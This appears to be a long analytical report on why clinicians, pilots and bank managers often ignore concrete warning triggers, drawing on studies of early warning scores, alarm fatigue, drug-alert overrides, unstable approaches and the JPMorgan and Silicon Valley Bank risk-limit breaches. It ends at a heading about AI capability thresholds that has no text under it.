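Families can use the rule only if they know about it, but just 32% of 2,047 people surveyed in September 2025 did. The government extended the rule to every maternity service in June 2026, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026). Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that emergency departments are due to follow by March 2028.

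### Switching off a trigger for one patient

Doctors can also stop a trigger from producing calls by changing a patient's limits. *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts* (Flabouris, Nandal and colleagues, 2015) measured how often this happened at the Royal Adelaide Hospital, where a coloured chart links single signs to three levels of response. Checks of 416 patients' charts on two days in 2013 found 559 readings that met a trigger.

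| Who should respond | Readings that met a trigger | Trigger switched off | No call, where the trigger was still on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency team | 34 | 23 (68%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| The patient's own medical and nursing team | 87 | 41 (47%) | 24 of 46 (52%) |
| Senior ward nurse | 438 | 156 (36%) | 213 of 282 (76%) |

Staff had switched off the most urgent triggers most often, for 23 of 34 readings. An audit that left out those 23 would find that staff called the emergency team for 6 of the other 11 readings, or 55%, compared with 18% of all 34. If audits leave out such readings, a hospital can raise its compliance rate by switching off more triggers, without staff making any more calls.

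Staff often didn't act on these triggers, even though they were observable. Over the full stays of the 206 sampled patients, staff recorded 98 systolic pressures below 90. They had switched off the trigger for 39 of these readings, and 36 led to a call. Counting readings exaggerates the failures, because a patient with five low pressures counts five times even if one call dealt with them all. The chart was also only a few months old.

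Many of the alterations were probably reasonable. Of the 29 patients in this sample who died, 28 had an order not to resuscitate, and doctors may have decided that an emergency team had little to offer them. In one of the American studies that O'Neill and colleagues reviewed, the software couldn't adjust its limits for patients whose usual readings fell outside them, so nurses had to keep notifying doctors about expected readings.

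When a doctor alters a limit for a good reason, the danger is that nobody changes it back. O'Neill and colleagues found that staff rarely reviewed altered limits, which in effect left some patients with no warning system. *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems* describes focus groups at six Danish hospitals in which nurses found the scores frustratingly inflexible but feared making mistakes when they modified them themselves.

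### Taking the decision away from staff

If nurses hesitate to call the emergency team and doctors obstruct them, a hospital can have software make the call. Samsung Medical Center, a 1,989-bed hospital in Seoul, did this in August 2016. Until then, staff phoned the team when a patient met any single criterion or worried them. Afterwards, software also calculated a Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) from five vital signs each time a nurse entered readings. The software texted the team if the score was 7 or more, and the team had to respond even if no one on the ward had decided to call.

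Na, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score*, compared patients whose early warning score was at least 7 when the team was called.

| | Before (March 2013 to July 2016) | After (August 2016 to December 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 639 | 957 |
| Median time from first meeting a single-sign criterion to the call | 60 minutes | 34 minutes |
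| Team gave only advice | 13% | 38% |
| Unplanned admission to intensive care | 72% | 41% |
| Died in hospital | 38.5% | 27.2% |

Na and colleagues think the calls came sooner because the software skipped a step. Nurses had always been allowed to call the team, but doctors made almost all the calls. A nurse would tell a junior doctor, who would examine the patient and then decide whether to phone.

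The median delay was still 34 minutes, and a quarter of the later calls took more than two hours. The software could not act until a nurse had entered the readings and the total score had reached 7. The delay was measured from when a patient met a single criterion, such as a very fast pulse, which could happen long before the score reached 7.

The fall in deaths is much less certain than the fall in delay. The study includes only patients whom the team saw, so it leaves out anyone in the earlier period who reached a total of 7 but for whom staff never called. The software probably caught more of these patients in the later period, and some of them may have been less ill. The team saw 318 more patients in the later period, which was equally long, and the number who received only advice rose by 272. The software also skipped patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, for whom staff could call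 in both periods. After adjusting for several differences between the groups, the study still found 27% lower odds of death in the later period, but other care may have improved over nearly seven years.

The hospital introduced a computed score and made the response automatic at the same time. The study therefore can't show whether software that called the team for every systolic pressure below 90 would have done better or worse than software that used the score.

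An alert that leaves the response to staff can easily have no effect. At the two American hospitals, staff ignored most alerts for a NEWS total of 7. But patients generally need more extreme readings to reach 7 on MEWS than on NEWS, because MEWS gives no points for low oxygen, so the MEWS alerts in Seoul were probably true more often.

Other studies don't show a consistent advantage for automatic calls. Na and colleagues cite one hospital where automatic activation was associated with fewer admissions to intensive care but no fewer deaths, and another where automated notifications were associated with lower mortality. In the CONCERN trial, patients did better when software gave staff a risk score. None of these studies compared two groups of wards that used the same trigger but had an automatic response in only one group, so they can't isolate the effect of removing the staff's decision to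 call.

Results from the Montreal ward suggest that hospitals can remove the intermediary without software. After nurses began phoning the senior resident directly instead of going through a junior doctor, the median time from deterioration to intervention fell from 3.4 hours to 5 minutes. However, the ward had also trained its staff and introduced new criteria, and the 5-minute figure covers only patients for whom somebody called. Emergency calls for cardiac arrest and similar crises fell from 2.2 to 1.2 per 1,000 patient-days on the ward and barely changed in the rest of the hospital. The ward's death rate stayed about the same.

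## What alarm and alert logs show

A bedside monitor alarm is one of the simplest concrete triggers. It sounds when a vital sign crosses a set limit, and staff only have to respond. Logs and video recordings show that they often respond late or not at all, so a concrete trigger is not enough on its own to make people act promptly.

### Nurses on camera

The most detailed evidence comes from a children's hospital in the United States. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) recorded 210 hours of video of 40 patients and their 36 nurses. Half of the patients were in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and half were on an ordinary ward. Reviewers watched the footage and classified each alarm as needing action if it led staff to treat the patient or consult a colleague at the bedside, or if it should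 have.

By that standard, 12.9% of the alarms about patients' conditions needed action in intensive care, compared with 1.0% on the ward. A nurse who went to every alarm would make about 8 trips for each useful one in intensive care and about 100 on the ward.

Of the intensive-care alarms, 76% correctly reflected the patient's state. Heart-rate alarms are the clearest example of correct alarms that needed no action. About 95% of them correctly indicated that the patient's heart was beating faster or slower than the limit allowed, but only 1% needed action.

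Bonafide and colleagues then timed how long nurses took to enter the room or look in when a potentially critical alarm went off with no clinician present. The median was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. Nurses took longer if, in the previous two hours, the same patient had set off many alarms that needed no action. The table gives the response time estimated by a statistical model and the observed time by which nurses had answered three-quarters of the alarms.

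| Recent alarms needing no action | Intensive care: estimated response | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: estimated response | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 8.0 min | 7.7 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.5 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 28.4 min | 15.6 min | 57.6 min |

The estimated times roughly tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward, although the differences between the bottom two rows could be due to chance. On the ward, the median response was slightly faster after 80 or more alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8 minutes), but the slow responses got much slower. Nurses may have stopped paying attention to some alarms, or they may have been busy with another patient.

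The sample was too small to adjust for how ill the patients were or how much other work the nurses had. Nurses may also have known from recent visits that a patient with constant alarms was fine. Being filmed could have made nurses respond faster, and 4 of the 36 said it did. All sessions took place during the day on weekdays, so the results may not apply to nights.

The study is also a weaker test of concrete wording than it first appears. The alarms had concrete triggers, and for most of them the system also sent a text to the nurse's phone, but the text gave only the room number and the word "monitor". A nurse at the far end of the corridor couldn't tell from the text whether the patient's oxygen had fallen or the heart rate was one beat over the limit.

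### What counts as a false alarm

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 77 beds produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day.

Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. The false share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm. Brushing teeth can produce a signal that looks like a lethal rhythm.

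The 88.8% false-alarm rate comes from only about 0.5% of the alarms in the study, and one patient produced 45% of the alarms the nurses checked. That patient alone doesn't explain the high rate, because even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms must have been false too.

Many true alarms needed no treatment either. The monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, not counting those of one patient whose implanted device corrected each episode. Only 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, when guidelines start to recommend drugs, and all 12 were life-threatening. Counting false alarms, about one tachycardia alarm in 300 signalled an episode that long, so a nurse who ignored these alarms would nearly always be right but would occasionally let a patient die.

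Some of the problem comes from limits that don't suit the patient. One patient had a persistent irregular rhythm with a heart rate of around 130 to 135, and the hospital's standard limit was 130. The monitor produced 15,433 high-heart-rate alarms for this patient, and 211 alarms of all kinds per hour over six days. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150. Lists of criteria for calling emergency teams often use the same limit, but it causes much less trouble there because nurses take readings every few hours, while a monitor takes them continuously.

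Articles on alarm fatigue often repeat that 72% to 99% of hospital alarms are false. *Alarm Problems Can Contribute to Deaths and Injuries*, in the medical device trade publication MD+DI, attributes the figure to a 2013 article in a journal of the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses. But researchers have used "false" in different ways, so the range is hard to interpret. In a 1994 study described in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, intensive care staff recorded 2,176 alarms over a week. They classed 68% as false and 26% as caused by staff handling the patient or equipment. Only 5.5% led to a change in treatment. The study could therefore support a false alarm rate of 68%, or 94% if alarms caused by handling also count as false.

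AACN's *Managing Alarms in Acute Care Across the Life Span* more carefully describes 89% to 99% of heart-monitor alarms in recent studies as "false or clinically insignificant". Better sensors could prevent false alarms, but not true alarms about harmless changes. To prevent those, a hospital needs a different limit, a delay before the alarm sounds, or a trigger that accounts for other signs.

### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss

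Prescribing software produces another kind of concrete alert. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn that it interacts with something the patient already takes, or that the patient is allergic to it. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. An older review cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts.

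More recent figures are no better. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that prescribers at one hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. The most common reason they gave was that they had noted the problem and would take precautions, so some overrides probably led to closer monitoring.

Overriding an alert is often the right decision. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions. When pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides, they recommended a change in 3.2% of them. Half of the alerts concerned a single combination of blood thinners.

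Ancker and colleagues studied what makes clinicians more likely to dismiss alerts. They analysed about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Acceptance of drug alerts was below 1%, too low for the researchers to learn much about what affected it.

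Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. This is a relative change, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% if each visit had one more. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode later repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% if they had first accepted it. This is unsurprising, since a doctor who has good reasons to skip a test will usually still have them when the reminder comes back.

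These are differences between clinicians, so they don't show that sending fewer reminders would make the same clinician accept more of them. Clinicians who received many reminders may have had patients the advice suited less well.

### Adding a severity level

Drug alerts also provide one of the few comparisons in which a risk level was added to a concrete warning. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) analysed 71,350 alerts from 2004 and 2005 at two academic hospitals that used the same service to check for interactions. One hospital displayed the alerts differently according to severity, and the other displayed them all alike.

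| Alerts accepted | Sorted by severity | Not sorted |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

A severity tier is a level of risk that experts assign to a pair of drugs in advance. Both hospitals warned about a specific interaction, but only one included the tier, so the result favours adding a risk level to a concrete alert. It doesn't support replacing risk levels with concrete signs, or the reverse.

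Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with the tiers because those alerts were "hard stops", which prevent the doctor from going ahead with the order. The moderately severe alerts are a better guide to what the tiers did, and doctors accepted nearly three times as many of them at that hospital as at the other. But only two hospitals took part, and their doctors, patients and screens may have differed in other ways.

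In other studies, severity made little difference. In the allergy study, prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of those about milder ones. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts Paterno and colleagues' result with a study of outpatient prescribing, in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts. The red alarms that people acted on in the laboratory were nearly always right. But doctors who see "very severe" on thousands of alerts about a combination they prescribed deliberately will probably learn to ignore those words.

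Monitors also grade their alarms by severity, and staff respond faster to the severe ones. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 340,000 signalled only a technical problem such as a loose electrode. Among the rest, the median time for staff to confirm an alarm was 11 seconds for severe alarms and 132 seconds for milder ones. A quarter of the milder alarms went unconfirmed for almost 15 minutes or longer.

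Here the grade reflects how extreme the reading is. An oxygen saturation between 80% and 90% sets off the milder alarm, and a lower one sets off the severe alarm. Staff may therefore have been responding to the patient's condition rather than to the grade. They also have to go to the bedside to confirm a severe alarm, whereas a milder one goes quiet by itself if the reading recovers, so they have little reason to confirm it quickly.

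### Reducing the number of alarms

Hospitals have tried to reduce alarm fatigue by removing unimportant alarms. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues changed the standard monitor settings in a 20-bed heart and transplant intensive care unit and retrained its nurses (*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, 2016). Alarms fell by a third, from 87.9 to 59.2 per patient-day.

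Nearly all of that reduction came from alarms that the hospital had switched off, mostly for extra heartbeats. Blood-pressure alarms, by far the most common, fell only from 38 to 34 per patient-day, and oxygen alarms didn't fall at all. The researchers surveyed nurses before and after the change but didn't measure how they responded to alarms. Among the 24 nurses who completed both surveys, attitudes hardly changed.

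Software that prompts nurses to adjust a patient's alarm limits had a smaller effect. In a 56-bed unit, the software showed a message when nurses kept silencing the same alarm or when a reading stayed outside its limit for a long time. The number of alarms it targeted fell by 4.7%, according to Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*. Afterwards, fewer nurses said they had encountered someone ignoring an important alarm, but this result relies on their memories, and the research team included the software's manufacturer.

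Two recent studies measured responses directly. One of them, *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), took place at a hospital in Ashdod, Israel, where managers gave nurses the authority to set alarm limits, which had previously belonged to doctors. Pairs of nursing students watched how staff reacted to alarms before and after the change. Even a glance towards the monitor counted as a response. The share of alarms that got a response rose from 65% to 69% in the children's unit and stayed at 50% in the adult unit. The researchers had left out alarms they judged irrelevant, so staff in the adult unit showed no visible reaction to half of the remaining alarms. Most nurses said they felt more confident about setting limits, but there is little sign that they responded to more alarms.

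The other study had better results without removing many alarms. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026) tested a laminated card placed under each monitor in one intensive care unit in Istanbul. The card reminded nurses to check the settings and identify the type of alarm. After 15 days, nurses answered medium-priority alarms in 30.1 seconds on average, down from 35.5, and high-priority ones in 10.0 seconds, down from 13.0. Repeated alarms fell by only 8–10%, so the faster responses probably didn't come from a quieter unit.

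This result is open to doubt because the researchers compared one unit with three others instead of assigning units at random, and the nurses knew that someone was observing them. It is also suspicious that the comparison units' average response time to medium-priority alarms, the spread around it and the number of repeated alarms were identical to the last decimal place in two separate 24-hour observations. A longer trial would be needed to show whether nurses still notice the card after a few months.

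### Discounting or overload

"Alarm fatigue" covers two explanations for why staff don't respond to alarms. They may discount alarms because they have learned, correctly, that few need action, or they may miss alarms they would have wanted to answer because they are overloaded with noise and interruptions. If staff are discounting alarms, their response to one should depend on how often that kind of alarm has mattered before, whereas if they are overloaded, it should depend on the total number of alarms, including other kinds and those from other patients.

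A hospital can test whether staff respond better to some alarms when others are removed. Johns Hopkins Bayview, a hospital in Baltimore, did something close to this in 2014, when it switched off drug-interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after. The share of drug orders that set off an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. The table covers only orders with a single alert, where it is clear which alert the prescriber was responding to.

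| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Drug allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

Acceptance rose only for interaction alerts, the kind that had become more serious on average, as discounting predicts. If overload were the problem, prescribers with fewer interruptions should also have paid more attention to the other alerts. Even the rise for interaction alerts may not reflect a change in behaviour, because prescribers may have been accepting 3.9% of the severe alerts all along. The number of interaction alerts they accepted fell by more than half, so the hospital also lost some warnings that had led prescribers to cancel an order. Alerts were still very common after the cut, and a larger one might have had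 a different effect.

Ancker and colleagues' results also fit discounting fairly well, although the team interprets them as overload. Their measure of overload included repeated alerts, which clinicians have the most reason to discount. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance, and clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. The team suspects that this last result reflects some unmeasured difference between patients.

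They also tested whether alerts lose their effect as people get used to them. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and acceptance probably fell because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But in another study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

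Overload is more plausible for alarms that make a noise. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in an American hospital after several alarms for a low heart rate, which nobody on the unit that day remembered hearing. Staff who had considered the alarms and dismissed them would probably have remembered at least one. In Sweden, staff took longer to confirm alarms when there were more of them, but the delay was mostly for milder alarms. By simple proportion, 100 more alarms an hour went with an extra 21 seconds to confirm a milder alarm and less than one extra second to confirm a severe one. Staff under pressure apparently still put the severe alarms first.

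Interviews in the same departments suggest another reason for slow responses. Nobody had the job of watching the central monitors, and almost everyone thought the whole team was responsible for the alarms. One doctor said when the nurse was away, the assistant nurse and the doctor might each leave an alarm unanswered because they thought it was "someone else problem". Having fewer or more accurate alarms wouldn't make it clearer who should respond.

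Bonafide and colleagues' study can't separate discounting from overload because they counted only earlier alarms from the same patient. Frequent alarms from one patient give the nurse more noise to deal with and more reason to distrust that patient's monitor. Researchers could separate the two effects by also counting alarms from the nurse's other patients. If one patient's alarms slow the nurse's response to other patients, overload is the likelier cause, but if they slow only the response to that patient, the nurse is probably discounting them. The comparison would also have to account for workload, since a nurse may be slow to reach a second patient because the first needs help.

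## Inquiries in aviation and banking

Airline pilots have a very concrete trigger for abandoning a landing, and they almost never act on it. An approach is "stable" if the aircraft has the right speed, rate of descent and settings for landing by the time it reaches a certain height. If it doesn't, the crew must go around, which means climbing away and trying again. Under criteria that the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, published in 2000, an airliner must be stable by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or poor visibility, and by 500 feet in clear weather. From then on it must be:

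- on the correct flight path, with only small corrections
- no slower than its reference landing speed, and no more than 20 knots faster
- descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute
- set up for landing, with the wheels and flaps in position and appropriate engine power
- past the point where the crew has finished all briefings and checklists

A single unmet condition requires a go-around, much as one abnormal sign is enough to call an emergency team. "Appropriate" power leaves some room for judgement, but the crew can read speed and descent rate from the instruments.

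### Three go-arounds in every hundred

*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), the Foundation's final report on the problem, puts unstable approaches at 3.5–4% of all approaches. Crews continue to land in 95–97% of the unstable ones. Curtis's *Go Around Decision Making* gives three figures for the share of crews who go around: 3% in an Airbus study, 4% when observers sat in the cockpit, and 3% in flight data that US airlines share.

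These figures come from routine flights, not accidents, so they are real response rates. But the sources may define an unstable approach differently. Most airlines require a go-around if an approach breaks even one of the criteria, whereas the US data system counts it as unstable only if it breaks more than two, so the crews in that data were ignoring fairly serious breaches.

If crews followed the rule every time, they would go around 13 or 14 times as often as they do. At these rates, 10,000 approaches include 350–400 unstable ones, and crews go around from only about 11 of those. Flight data from nearly 500,000 flights show about 29 go-arounds per 10,000 approaches for all reasons. Go-arounds carry their own risks, and one in ten go-around reports records a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits.

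Most unstable approaches also end in a normal landing, so pilots learn that they can usually ignore the trigger safely. It is still a useful warning. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) estimates that an adverse event, usually a hard landing, a landing too far down the runway or a tail strike, is 80–100 times more likely after an unstable approach that the crew continues. The chance of harm on any one flight may still be low. The regulator issued the notice in August 2026 because crews were continuing more unstable approaches to landing.

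As with bedside alarms, a concrete trigger isn't enough to ensure that crews act. We can't rule out that it helps, though, because there is no comparison with airlines that tell crews to go around when the risk seems "high", and those crews might go around even less often.

### Why pilots continue

Blajev and Curtis used a survey of 2,340 pilots around the world. In the previous five years, about half had both gone around from an unstable approach and landed from one. The researchers randomly chose which event each of these pilots should describe, so differences in the answers are unlikely to have come from comparing cautious pilots with bold ones.

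| Pilots' answers | Described a go-around | Described a landing |
|---|---|---|
| The instability seemed risky or unmanageable (1–6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Agreed with the company's policies on unstable approaches (1–6) | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Company pressure to land influenced the decision (1–4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Pressure from other pilots to land influenced the decision (1–4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| The weather allowed them to fly by sight | 73% | 85% |
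| We should not have made that decision (1–6) | 1.43 | 4.15 |

Before the decision, pilots who landed and pilots who went around differed most in how dangerous the approach seemed to them. Those who landed knew the limits about as well as the others, but they thought they could manage, so in effect they used their own assessment of the risk instead of the written trigger.

Blajev and Curtis also blame criteria that pilots consider unrealistic. When asked for their own limits, pilots said the aircraft should be on its flight path by about 800 feet, but that they could correct its speed and descent rate as late as 500 feet. Yet pilots in the two randomly assigned groups agreed with their companies' policies almost equally. Dislike of the rule may help explain why non-compliance is so common, but it doesn't explain why similar pilots sometimes go around and sometimes land.

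What the other pilot says seems to matter more. Across the whole survey, 56% of those describing a go-around remembered somebody prompting the crew to make one, compared with 13% of those describing a landing. Fewer than half of the pilots who had landed had discussed a go-around at all. According to Blajev and Curtis, most of these crews carried on without anyone deciding to.

Memory could exaggerate these differences, because a pilot who landed safely may later remember the approach as less risky than it seemed at the time. Curtis reports that the survey's psychological measures identified the crew's decision 86% of the time, compared with 60% for the details of the instability. But the pilots answered the psychological questions knowing what they had done and how it had turned out.

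Crews can also misunderstand a measured trigger. *E190 continued unstable approach into Darwin* (2025), a summary of an investigation by Australia's transport safety agency, the ATSB, describes a jet that was too high, too fast and descending too quickly as it passed 1,000 feet. The crew wrongly thought that because they could see the runway, they had until 500 feet to stabilise the approach. At 500 feet they thought they were stable, but they were still too fast and the flaps were in the wrong position. They corrected the flaps and landed without incident. The airline's procedures had been unclear about when a crew could use the lower height.

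### Managers who didn't know

Pilots had little reason to expect trouble for landing from an unstable approach, since at most about half thought their company reprimanded pilots for it. Blajev and Curtis also surveyed 128 airline managers. The 34 who estimated the industry's compliance rate put it at 20% on average, about seven times the actual rate. Few of the invited managers took part, and those who did were probably more interested in the problem than the rest.

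Many airlines had also set their monitoring software to report an approach only if it broke more than one criterion. Breaking just one violated the written rule, but nobody in the office would hear about it.

A couple of airlines told the Foundation privately that their crews complied almost every time. If that is true, the trigger can't be the main obstacle to compliance, since these airlines presumably used much the same measurements as other airlines. The report doesn't say how they achieved this, so better management is only a plausible explanation.

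### A rule that crews might follow

Blajev and Curtis proposed separating the height at which an aircraft should be stable from the height at which a go-around becomes compulsory.

| | Criteria from 2000 | Proposal from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels and flaps set | 1,000 ft in poor visibility, 500 ft in clear weather | About 1,000 ft in any weather |
| Fully stable | 1,000 ft in poor visibility, 500 ft in clear weather | 500 ft in any weather |
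| Compulsory go-around if unstable | Below the same heights | At 300 ft or below |
| Maximum speed above the reference speed | 20 knots | 10 knots |

Above 300 feet, a crew could continue the approach only if it could still meet the next target. The proposal accepts some unstable approaches at heights where the crew has time to correct them, in the hope that pilots will take the final limit seriously. To check that 300 feet was high enough, the researchers considered an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute, about twice the normal rate, with its engines idling. If the engines need eight seconds to produce enough power to climb, the aircraft loses 200 feet, leaving a margin of 100 feet.

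The proposal also changes what the crew says. On every approach, the pilot who isn't flying would state at each height whether the aircraft was stable, and would repeat any warning until the problem was fixed. At 300 feet, the call for an unstable aircraft would be "go around" instead of "not stabilized". Because a call would always be expected, silence would indicate a problem, whereas under many existing procedures it could mean either that all was well or that a junior pilot didn't dare to speak. Blajev and Curtis think automatic warnings might help most, because they don't depend on a pilot's willingness to challenge the captain.

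Air Canada tried a version of this by making a go-around compulsory if an approach was still unstable at 200 feet. According to Air Canada's *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)*, its rate of unstable approaches continued to landing fell from 1.10 in 2019 to 0.36, a drop of about two-thirds (the airline's slides say 74%). Some of that drop may reflect the new limit, since an approach that becomes stable by 200 feet may no longer count. But flying also seems to have improved, as the rate of aircraft flying well above the ideal descent path between 1,000 and 200 feet fell from 1.65 to 0.37. The airline made the change as the pandemic began, so lighter air traffic may have helped. Neither figure measures the share of unstable approaches that now end in a go-around.

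At Porter, another Canadian airline, go-arounds rose from 0.75 to 1.73 per 1,000 flights after a change of procedure. This is closer to what a safety manager would want, although the rate would also rise if more approaches became unstable.

Regulators and airlines don't all favour lower limits. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that a lower limit for visual approaches may encourage pilots to rush them, and the airline in the Darwin case raised its limit for straight-in visual approaches to 1,000 feet. The British notice puts more weight on reversing the burden of proof. Captains may still land from an unstable approach, but they should be able to name a specific hazard, such as an aircraft fault, that makes going around more dangerous.

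### JPMorgan's risk limits

Banks limit their trading with figures from models. A common one is value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most that a portfolio is likely to lose over a short period, excluding rare disasters. The bank can change the formula used to calculate it.

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to repay. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a bipartisan staff report for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined the loss. According to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going*, an article on the report's findings, the London office responsible broke its risk limits 330 times in the first four months of 2012. A limit that stays broken for weeks may be counted many times, so the bank probably faced fewer than 330 separate decisions.

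Managers, risk staff and traders at the bank routinely received reports of the breaches, but these led to no in-depth review and required no immediate action to reduce the risk, according to a passage from the Senate report in Common Dreams (2013). Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate's findings, describes one limit that the office had exceeded by 1,074% and had been breaking for 71 days by mid-April. In February, when breaches of this kind had reached about 270% of the permitted amount, the executive in charge agreed to raise the limit, writing "I have no memory of this limit" and calling it outdated.

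The bank also switched to a new VaR model that, according to the same summary, cut the measured risk by 50% overnight. The lower figure alone doesn't prove manipulation, since a bank can have good reasons to replace a model. But according to Dawn, the Senate investigators had emails in which one of the bank's quantitative staff explained how to rearrange the modelling so that the growing risk didn't show. Another model had indicated possible losses of $6.3 billion, very close to the eventual loss, and a risk manager dismissed that figure as "garbage".

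### Silicon Valley Bank's deposits

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates reduced the value of its long-term bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. In a review published that spring, the Federal Reserve found that the bank's parent company had broken its own long-term limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, the company responded to a breach by changing its assumptions about how long deposits would last, which the Federal Reserve called "counterintuitive", instead of reducing the risk. Over the same period it removed hedges that would have protected it against higher rates.

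The assumption about how long deposits will stay matters because a bank gains from cheap deposits when rates rise, and it gains more the longer depositors leave their money there. In the invented example below, a bank has $100 billion of assets and $90 billion of deposits, and so $10 billion of equity. Its limit allows a rise in rates of two percentage points to wipe out at most 30% of that equity. For each point, the assets lose about 4% of their value, and the value of what the bank owes depositors falls by about 2% or 3%, depending on how long it assumes the deposits will stay.

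| Effect of a two-point rise | Deposits last about 2 years | Deposits last about 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on assets | $8.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Gain on deposits | $3.6 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Fall in equity | $4.4 billion (44%) | $2.6 billion (26%) |
| Limit of 30% | Broken | Met |

By assuming that depositors will stay longer, the bank gets back within its limit without selling any bonds. That assumption could be true of some banks, so an outsider would find it hard to reject. But higher rates also give depositors a reason to move their money elsewhere, so a bank that assumes they will stay longer has to explain why.

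### Overriding and recalculating

Pilots can ignore a descent rate of 1,400 feet per minute, and usually do, but they can't change it by making a different assumption about the aircraft. A bank that breaks a limit can ignore it too, as JPMorgan did for months, but it can also recalculate the figure until it falls within the limit.

An unstable approach stays in the flight data whether or not the crew went around, so investigators can count how often crews failed to do so. But once a bank has changed its model, the breach disappears from later reports, and the bank's compliance seems to improve. A bank could make breaches harder to hide by reporting the old and new figures side by side for a year after any change.

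The weakness comes from who controls the formula, not from using a score. A nurse can't lower a patient's NEWS2 total by changing how it is calculated, because the Royal College of Physicians sets the points. Observable triggers aren't completely safe either. When an airline sets its software to report only approaches that break two criteria, approaches that break only one disappear from managers' reports, much as the banks' breaches did.

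Outside supervision didn't help either bank, although it is supposed to be a main advantage of a clear trigger. JPMorgan's regulator received reports of the breaches and the model changes and raised no concerns at the time. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal Federal Reserve report had noted a breach of the bank's interest-rate limits by the end of 2021. The review partly blames the Federal Reserve's shift towards less assertive supervision. Supervisors also rate a bank's soundness, which is a judged level, and the review found that downgrades had become harder in practice.

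This evidence doesn't give a response rate for banks, because investigators examined these two for having lost enormous sums or collapsed. A bank that breaches a limit doesn't get a Senate inquiry if it sells the risky position and has an ordinary year, or if it changes its model and gets lucky. The inquiries would therefore look the same whether banks responded to 90% of their breaches or 10%. To compare banks with the 3% of crews who go around, researchers would need a record of every limit breach at a representative group of banks, including breaches that ended when somebody changed the model.

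## AI capability thresholds and what developers did when models came near them

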